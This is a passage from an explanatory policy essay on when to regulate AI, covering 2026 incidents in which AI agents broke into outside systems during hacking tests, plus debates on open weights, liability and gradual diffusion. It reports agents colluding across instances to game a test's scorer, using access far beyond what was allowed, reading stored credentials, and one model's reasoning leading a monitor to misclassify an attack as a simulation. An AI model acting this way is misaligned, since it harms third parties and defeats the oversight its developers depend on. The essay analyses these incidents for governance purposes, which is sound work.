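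OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety research group, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could get passing marks on tasks that seemed impossible.

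Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to fool, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, the staff on duty traced an alarm from a security tool to a hacking test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. The responders took the service offline, and the tests resumed two days later. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had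 attacked it, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, while investigating an alarm about its own network.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents had also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from the tool that detects intruders. The problem may have started before the tests, since some models had received rewards during training after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which can reinforce the habit.

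The outside investigation has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although Wijk and colleagues write that they disclose any important removals. They looked mainly at one week in July and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so the account of the missed warnings is the company's.

### Breaches at other companies and in Australia

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports that three models broke into the systems of three real organisations, the first time in April. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems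 in about an hour. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

These models did not have to break out, because a mistake in the set-up had left internet access open, although Anthropic had told them they had none. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but later concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also reported a fourth breach, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

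Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, again after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to a news report quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The same testing contractor, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic. Regulating only AI developers would therefore have missed some of the places where the breaches began.

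Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs an incident in Australia from documents that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days.

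The damage was modest, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. But the agency that ran the portal knew nothing about the breach until OpenAI's email 83 days later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not written. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

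### Use inside the company

Besides testing an unreleased model, a developer may have it write software, run experiments and help design the next model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most capable systems could do much of their work inside the companies that built them, where governments and the public know little about what the systems can do or how the companies use them.

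The report describes two main dangers. In the first, a company gives AI systems a growing share of its research work, and the systems pursue aims the company did not intend and cannot easily detect. Each generation helps build the next, so the problem could grow before anyone outside the company has used the system. In the second, the systems work as intended, but a small group of people uses them to gain a very large advantage without any outside check. The report's proposals include rules on which employees may use such a system and for what purposes, an internal body to oversee that use, and arrangements for sharing some information with governments. It points out that other dangerous activities, such as research on harmful biological agents, already face rules long before a product reaches the market.

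These scenarios require systems well beyond the near-average level, at least in AI research, and neither has happened. The 2026 breaches only partly support the concern. They confirm that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company and that the company may not notice. But the breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents occurred in hacking tests, where developers had removed safeguards and told the models to attack something. Asking an internal model to tidy a spreadsheet is probably less risky. The Medicare breach is closer to ordinary use, because OpenAI had only asked the agent to research medical spending. But that was also an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards.

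OpenAI and Anthropic also monitored ordinary internal use more closely than tests, the activity that led to the breaches. OpenAI has said it focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs because it considered them the most dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring of internal coding agents left out tests, especially those run by outside firms. This could mean that monitoring works and that companies should extend it to tests. It could also mean that companies are poor at guessing where the danger lies, in which case a future problem may come from another activity that nobody thought worth monitoring.

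The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, would start even earlier. In its *Why we should regulate AI before development*, researcher David Janků argues that tests before release come too late for a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists, since someone could steal it or deploy it by accident. He wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety assurances before development begins. Such a rule would cover all the harm that testing and internal use can cause. It would also require regulators to judge a system that nobody can yet examine, which worsens the lack of information that the Collingridge dilemma associates with acting early.

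### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that finds a serious flaw in an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Anyone can keep the flawed version, and someone planning a fraud might have good reason to. A developer can therefore postpone publishing a model but can't reverse it. If the developer waits six months, users lose six months of benefits, but it can still publish the model afterward.

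The theft or leak of a model's weights has the same effect as deliberately publishing them. Janků gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, a language model whose weights appeared online soon after Meta offered it to approved researchers in 2023. A rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights would not have prevented this, but better security or a smaller group of approved users might have.

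Open models also limit what governments can achieve by restricting closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed models by about four months. Suppose that in January a developer finishes a closed model that is good enough at hacking to justify keeping it from the public. If an open model reaches the same level four months later, anyone with suitable hardware could use that ability from May. The restriction would still have given defenders four months to repair their systems, which could matter a great deal. But a legislature that began work in January and needed 24 months would finish 20 months after the open model appeared.

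The interval may be somewhat longer. If the four months are counted from the closed model's public release, and the developer had been using the model privately for six weeks before that, then five and a half months pass between the first internal use and the open equivalent. A government that first learns of the model from news of its release has six weeks less to act than one that learned of it on the first day of internal use.

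The UK's AI Security Institute cautions against generalising such gaps. An average across many tests can misstate the gap for any one ability. Open models might quickly match closed ones on popular programming tests, which their developers have strong reasons to train for, but take much longer to match them at attacking a defended network. The gap also depends on a small number of companies continuing to spend large sums on models and then give them away. OpenAI predicted in August that open models would soon have abilities comparable to those of the models in the July incident, but this prediction also deserves some caution because OpenAI competes with the companies that publish open models.

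Publishing a given model may still be reasonable, since irreversibility makes a mistake more harmful but no more likely. Publishing the weights of a system that drafts letters and reconciles invoices may do little harm, and researchers could then find flaws that its developer had missed. The case for a check before publication is much stronger when tests have found a specific dangerous ability, because rules that respond to harm after release could not be applied to the copies.

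### Systems that people depend on

Closed models can also become hard to withdraw because of the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Once the hypothetical office system has replaced a firm's billing clerks, the firm cannot easily go back to its old way of working.

One firm in that position could hire new clerks, but many firms could not all do so at once. Suppose 1,000 firms have each replaced ten clerks, and a regulator then discovers that the system regularly sends payments to the wrong accounts. If the regulator orders all the firms to stop using it, they will need 10,000 clerks in the same week. If only 3,000 trained people are looking for work, 700 firms will have nobody to send out invoices. The regulator will probably let the system keep running until its developer can fix it, and customers will keep losing money in the meantime.

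In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks, made changes and restored it. Many users were annoyed, but few businesses depended on it yet. By August 2025, some users were so attached to GPT-4o that when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which did better on most tests, the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days.

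OpenAI's treatment of the two models in the Hugging Face breach fits the same pattern. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, which affected no customers because the model had none. GPT-5.6 was still on sale when the company published its report in August. OpenAI had a good reason to treat them differently, since the commercial version of GPT-5.6 had safeguards that the tested version lacked. But withdrawing GPT-5.6 would also have disrupted its users' work.

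Dependence, however, is a weaker reason than irreversibility for rules before deployment, because it builds up gradually. A regulator could let firms install the system but require them to keep a way of working without it, such as a few trained clerks and a copy of their records that other software can read. This requirement would have to take effect before the clerks left, but not necessarily before the first sale. Keeping spare clerks costs money, and a firm that sees its competitors dismissing theirs will want to do the same.

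### Where liability falls short

People who are harmed can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful even if no regulator foresees the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell set out when this works. Liability has the advantage over regulation where companies know more than regulators about the risks of their work, as AI developers do. It fails where a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or might never face a lawsuit.

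Both failures reduce what a company can expect to lose. If harm of size *H* occurs with probability *p*, the company has assets *A*, and there is a chance *t* that someone traces the harm to it and wins, then

expected loss to society = *p* × *H*

expected loss to the company = *p* × *t* × min(*H*, *A*)

Suppose a company with assets of $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20 million would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an expected $250 million of damage, so society would want the company to buy it. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so even if victims are certain to trace the damage to it, its own expected saving is only $25 million, just enough to justify the cost. If victims have only an even chance of tracing the damage, the saving falls to $12.5 million, and a company that cares only about its own losses will not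 buy it.

The 2026 breaches were too small to bankrupt anyone, but they were difficult to trace. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but did not know who was responsible when it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into did not know there was anything to trace. In each case, the developer confirmed the link by searching its own records. A developer would have no such records for an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer.

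It is also unclear which law a company breaks when its agent does something nobody told it to do. Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access. An Australian government task force set up after the Medicare breach is examining whether OpenAI broke the law and whether existing law suits such cases, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

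These problems are much less serious for most mistakes a near-average system might make. If the invented office system pays the wrong supplier $8,000, the customer will notice and can use the records to establish what happened, and the company that sold the system can afford to pay. A legislature could also require developers to carry insurance, which would help pay for damage that exceeds their assets and give insurers a reason to inspect them. Liability is weakest for rare, very large harms and for harms whose victims never find out, so rules that apply in advance can add the most in those cases.

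### Whether reaction worked

Critics of early regulation can point to the same incidents as evidence that reacting to problems is good enough. The companies found the breaches and told the victims, and none of the incidents led to a catastrophe. They then paused some of their work to fix the causes, although no law required it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first of these pauses and the new security measures that came with it. OpenAI also kept many jobs involving its next model, Astra, on hold until they met a higher security standard.

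Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside firms, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Before restarting the tests, it built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempts to escape and alerts a person. It also asked the outside firms that test its models without safeguards to check that their test environments are sealed and that the tasks are solvable.

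The companies seem to have learned something. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Kwon told the October hearing that after OpenAI began monitoring training in real time, it warned the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. When Anthropic recreated the situation in which its Mythos 5 model had published malicious software, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Collingridge hoped people would manage technology this way, by making mistakes small enough to discover and correct.

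The reply is fair, but discovery was slow in several of the cases.

| Breach | When it happened in 2026 | When the developer found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An alarm about OpenAI's own network |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | A review of past agent runs |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
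| Anthropic, fourth | January | August or later | Collecting records for METR |

A delay of several weeks did not matter much when the agents were only trying to pass a test. But OpenAI's agents spread through much of Hugging Face's network in half a day, so the same delay would matter if an agent were copying itself to other computers.

Discovery also depended on what the companies chose to do. Anthropic looked for breaches because OpenAI had announced one, and OpenAI announced its breach after Hugging Face had made the attack public. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the other cases might have stayed hidden for much longer. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary disclosures and would support a mandatory one. OpenAI also wanted to establish the facts before contacting the victims, which was reasonable, but the delay left a government agency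 with an unrepaired weakness for a month.

The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if 100 similar, independent incidents all ended without one, the chance of catastrophe in each could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03). The actual incidents were not independent, since many came from the same few models, and later agents will be more capable. Luck may also have played a part. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, which the company at first found encouraging. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the same episode, it continued the attack in most cases.

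Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a personal essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. That it might be the last is a guess, and other incidents have come to light since. But the reactive approach depends on a series of such warning shots, serious enough to make people act and mild enough to recover from, and nobody can arrange for failures to follow that pattern. The tests continued even after OpenAI's own warnings in May and June, which were the mildest of all.

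### Rules for testing and rules for release

The phrase "govern before deployment" usually suggests that developers should need approval before selling a model. That rule alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was never going to sell the model that did most of the damage, so it would have had no reason to apply for approval. Where the models were candidates for release, the harm came from the tests that a developer runs to decide whether release is safe.

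An approval rule could even make such incidents more common. If regulators demand evidence about hacking ability, developers and their contractors will run more hacking tests with the safeguards off. Those tests may well be worthwhile, but the law also has to address the conditions in which they are run. The approval review might also have missed the problem, since Anthropic's own audits before release had not shown that its models would behave so badly.

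The breaches much more directly support rules about testing and internal use. Such rules could require developers and their contractors to confirm that test environments are sealed, monitor agents while they run, and tell victims promptly. A duty to stop a test after an alarm like the one on 27 June might have prevented the July attack. METR has called for independent investigators to have deep access after an incident, including to the training that may have caused it. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

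The incidents are in some ways reassuring about closed models on general release. OpenAI and Anthropic both believe that the safeguards on their commercial products would have caught most of this behaviour. Anthropic tested this and found that the safeguards on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. Another of its monitors, however, would have missed the one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as a simulation. The same reassurance does not apply to open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. The incidents therefore give more reason to worry about publishing the weights of a model that hacks well than about selling access to it.

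In the invented case, strict rules on internal use would achieve little. During the two months when only the company's own employees used the office system, a misdirected payment would mostly have cost the company its own money, and the company had a strong reason to notice. The committee has more reason to act before employers dismiss the clerks who could take over if the system had to stop.

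## Whether gradual deployment gives society enough time

One of the main replies to the argument for early rules is that institutions can adapt while an AI system spreads. AI developers make this a strategy by releasing a series of improving systems so that people can learn from each one. Researchers who study how earlier technologies spread predict that institutions will have time to adapt, because people and firms usually take a long time to change how they work. People often cite the strategy and the prediction together, but slow adoption makes the strategy less effective.

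### Releasing systems in order to learn from them

OpenAI explained the strategy, which developers call iterative deployment, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan for a powerful system before anyone had used one. It argued that releasing weaker systems first would let users discover the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and would give the economy time to adjust and legislators time to write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

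This is close to Collingridge's advice to move in small steps and prefer mistakes that people can correct. OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted, for example because new systems helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race. It did not say what evidence would show such a shift or who would judge it, so the promise lacks the measurable trigger of an if-then commitment.

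Gradual deployment depends on lessons from one system applying to the next. Some lessons do apply. For example, a company that finds people confiding in an early chatbot can expect them to confide in a later one. But a chatbot that only writes text reveals little about the mistakes an agent will make once it can send money. Institutions also have to learn faster than the systems change. OpenAI released at least five successors to GPT-5 in the 13 months after August 2025, so a regulator that spent a year studying how offices used GPT-5 would have described a product that had already been replaced several times.

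Two years after setting out the strategy, OpenAI doubted in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that society could always adjust in this way. The paper describes two schools of thought. One expects AI to develop like the printing press or the internet, with time for people to adapt and for conventional policy to work. OpenAI thought the systems of late 2025 fit this view and wanted almost all uses of them to face minimal additional regulation. The other school expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to develop and spread at unprecedented speed. OpenAI reasoned that if society could not adapt to that in the normal way, typical regulation probably could not do much either. Companies would instead have to work closely with government agencies in several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

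By this reasoning, new regulation is mostly unnecessary if change is slow and mostly ineffective if it is fast. That conclusion is convenient for a company that would be regulated. The reasoning leaves out rules that legislators could pass while change is slow and that would apply if it sped up. OpenAI may since have become less doubtful about regulation, given that Kwon supported mandatory incident disclosure in October 2026.

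Altman puts more trust in people's ability to adapt. In an interview that Windows Central reported, he predicted that AGI would go "whooshing by" and change the world less than expected. He also expected some bad things to happen, as they had with earlier technologies. That is a candid description of iterative deployment, because when a company learns from a harmful mistake after release, the mistake has already hurt some users.

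### Why diffusion could take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case that AI will diffuse slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on the same slow social processes as those of earlier technologies. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity.

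The essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (which may require firms, norms and laws to change). Narayanan's slides of the same title divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and list what slows each stage.

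| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Reliability lags behind ability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are risky |
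| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training practices.

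Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each version had to be safe enough to try on real roads before it could supply data for the next. The program AlphaZero, which could learn chess safely by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours.

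Most of these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to be gradual even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. A better model cannot by itself change a hospital's procedures or the law on who may sign a prescription.

But a near-average system might avoid some of the delay. Factories had to be redesigned to get the most from electric motors, whereas a system that can read a clerk's emails and use a clerk's software may fit into the office as it is. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

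Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit. Nobody has written down which customers always pay late or which supplier's invoices need a phone call, so an AI system has to learn these things separately in each workplace. A new clerk learns them within a few months, but a system that forgets each day's work, as GPT-5 did, cannot. Better long-term memory could therefore speed up diffusion more than further gains in mathematics.

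### Adoption and output so far

According to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers, which cost far more, reached only 20% in three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

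Use has grown since then. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500 million in March 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, doubling about every 14 months.

Technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. On the simplest such curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which means this ratio grew by a factor of about 1.28. If it kept growing at that rate, half of US firms would use AI by late 2029 and 90% by late 2035. Two readings are too few for a forecast, and rounding alone could put the halfway date anywhere from early 2029 to early 2031. Still, the pace is consistent with a process that takes a decade or more, especially since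 a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised its work.

These rates can be compared with the 24 months that the invented committee needs.

| Measure | Recent pace | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% in 8 months | 1.7-fold |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 500 million to 1.2 billion in 18 months | 3.2-fold |
| Length of task that AI can complete in tests | Doubling about every four months | 64-fold |

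If a harm grows in proportion to use, it would double or triple between the time the committee began work and the time its rules took effect. That would be unpleasant but probably manageable. If the harm instead depends on what the best systems can do, the committee could write rules for a kind of system that developers had long since surpassed.

Counts of users also exaggerate how much people have changed their habits. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. They also point to a survey in which most US doctors said they used AI, but many meant tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot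 for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year.

This evidence supports the prediction of slow diffusion but weakens the case for iterative deployment, because people cannot learn much from a system they hardly use. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it was "immense". If so, when a company releases a more capable system, the public's experience mostly reflects what earlier systems could do, and legislators who rely on that experience will underestimate the new one.

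Software development is a useful test of how far AI's abilities turn into results, because language models are unusually good at it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before. The extra code may have improved the programs in ways that downloads do not reflect, or it may still have been waiting for people to review and test it.

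Employment figures are harder to interpret. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May 2026, noted that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In August the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also reported no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI caused this gap, it had a large effect on one group when only about a fifth of firms were using it.

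Remote work could explain some of the gap instead. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are jobs people can do from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them. If AI is responsible, young people should be losing ground in exposed jobs even where everyone works on site, whereas the effect of remote work should appear in home-based jobs that AI barely affects.

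### How Narayanan and Kapoor have refined their view

The prediction about timing has hardly changed. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the main effects to unfold over decades. But he and Kapoor have become clearer about what could make the prediction fail and which dangers it covers.

Narayanan and Kapoor used to think that people overestimated the speed of AI adoption simply because the change they are living through always feels larger than past ones. In the September 2025 guide, they said they had been wrong about this. People came to the internet gradually in the 1990s, as computers became cheaper and connections faster, and many had practised at work or at a friend's house before they bought a computer. A new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and each has to decide whether to use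 it without that practice. Narayanan and Kapoor think this speeds up diffusion only slightly, because habits and organisations still change slowly. But it does leave careless early users with less protection from their own inexperience.

AI self-improvement has also become more prominent in their work. The guide said that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, although a note acknowledged that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if they achieved it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of Narayanan's July keynote, says that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation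 that will seek evidence on self-improvement and the pace of diffusion. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to hold back AI's effects, but also say that institutions need serious reforms.

Kapoor and Narayanan clarified in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion but their argument about misuse does not. A criminal can use a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can absorb an attack. The best-known supporters of the slow-diffusion argument therefore do not use it to dismiss worries about AI-assisted hacking.

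### Resilience and the time it takes

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep working, rather than on restricting powerful models. They follow Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution are applied before harm occurs, while liability and resilience mainly deal with it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI poorly because a system's risks are so hard to establish before deployment.

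They illustrate the idea with phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into revealing a password. A model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud when somebody asks it for a persuasive email. If the developer makes the model refuse, honest businesses lose a useful tool. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people without taking that tool away, and work just as well against messages that humans write.

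Narayanan and Kapoor's list of resilience measures includes early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, transparency from developers and more technical expertise in government. A government has to set up most of these before harm occurs, so they count as anticipatory governance. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting who can build or obtain capable models, a policy they call nonproliferation. They think it makes a society depend on a single barrier, which a theft of weights or a cheaper training method could suddenly remove. Even so, they accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare.

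Resilience also takes a long time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan want better defences for hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies, which would require legislation, money and cooperation between many bodies. They admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. By May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. Slow diffusion would give a government years to prepare, but the US government was making little use of that time.

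### Three conditions for learning as a system spreads

Gradual deployment protects people from a harm under three conditions. The harm must grow with adoption, so that it is still small while few people use the system. Someone must be able to detect it while it is small, and someone must be able to withdraw or change the system before the harm becomes large. If any of these conditions fails, releasing the system slowly may only postpone the harm. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of harm.

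| Harm | Grows with adoption? | Visible early? | Can someone withdraw the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Mostly | Partly, but the cause is disputed | Yes, but the jobs may not return |
| Over-reliance | Yes | Rarely | With increasing difficulty |
| Cyber misuse | No | Sometimes | Only if the developer hosts the model |
| Harm in testing | No | Not reliably | Usually |

Gradual deployment gives society the most time to respond when the harm is job loss. Firms seldom dismiss anyone because of a system they have not installed, although some may stop hiring because they expect to install one soon. Radiology gives some reason for patience. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show that the profession is still projected to grow for decades. But a government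 might not recognise real losses quickly. Economists can measure the gap for young workers and still disagree about its cause, and a legislature that waits for them to agree may lose years. Withdrawing the system would not automatically restore the jobs either, particularly for people who never got the first job where they would have learned the work.

Over-reliance also grows with adoption, but it is much harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the vehicle was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still disagree about the effects on users, and regulators have been slow to act. Until a payment goes wrong, a clerk who has stopped checking the office system's payments looks no different from one who checks them all. The firm also wouldn't discover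 how much its staff had forgotten until the system stopped working.

Chatbots provide evidence for and against learning through release. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most observers did not foresee "AI psychosis", a term for delusions that people associate with chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. Many people did predict that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but this had not materialised by September 2025. Release therefore gave a better picture of both risks than forecasting had. But people discovered the first risk only after it had harmed users, and by then many users were attached to particular models such as GPT-4o.

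Cyber misuse fails the first condition, because one capable attacker can do great damage while nearly everyone else still uses AI only for minor tasks such as editing emails. Slow diffusion could make the damage worse. An attacker can start using a new model the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract and trained staff before it can use the same model to find weaknesses in its own network. Patients' records would be exposed during that delay, even though the delay also protects the hospital's clerks from losing their jobs.

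Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders have coped with a similar change before. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided human experts for years, and anyone could download many of them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan also say that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders may eventually regain the advantage, but that would not help organisations attacked before then.

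Harm during testing occurs before any customer has adopted the system. According to the guide, AI's benefits and risks arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. The breaches of 2026 are counterexamples, unless running a test counts as deployment. Waiting for AI to spread would not have revealed them any sooner, since OpenAI took weeks to find and report the intrusion into Medicare's portal. Testing usually meets only one of the conditions, that the system can be withdrawn, because a research model has no customers.

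### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 was an unusually cautious example of iterative deployment. On 1 September the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Two days later it began giving access to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and business customers to follow "over the coming days". The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would restrict the full abilities to a small group of testers.

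The release was therefore staged in both time and ability. The stages in time were short, and a legislature could hardly have arranged a hearing between them. A few days may be enough to learn whether the servers can handle the load and whether users can easily get around the safeguards, but not whether firms will stop hiring junior staff or clerks will stop checking payments. Those effects take months to develop and longer to appear in statistics.

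The restriction on hacking was more useful because it did not depend on ordinary users adopting Astra slowly. As long as the safeguards work, only a few people can use the most dangerous abilities, and OpenAI can monitor them and end their access. With the restriction, hacking comes close to meeting all three conditions, when it would otherwise fail the first.

The protection is temporary. If open models follow about four months behind, attackers could have similar abilities early in 2027. By then, the testers would have to find the flaws in widely used software, its makers would have to fix them, and thousands of hospitals and schools would have to install the fixes. If those institutions update their systems as slowly as they adopt other technology, many will still be vulnerable when the open models arrive.

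## The cost of regulating too early and how to weigh it against delay

Slow adoption gives hospitals little protection from hackers, but that does not mean legislatures should have regulated AI years ago. A rule written before anyone understands a system may miss the danger, keep useful products off the market and stay in force long after people recognise the mistake. Critics of early regulation therefore argue both that there is time to wait and that later rules are better, because the people who write them know more.

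### The case for waiting

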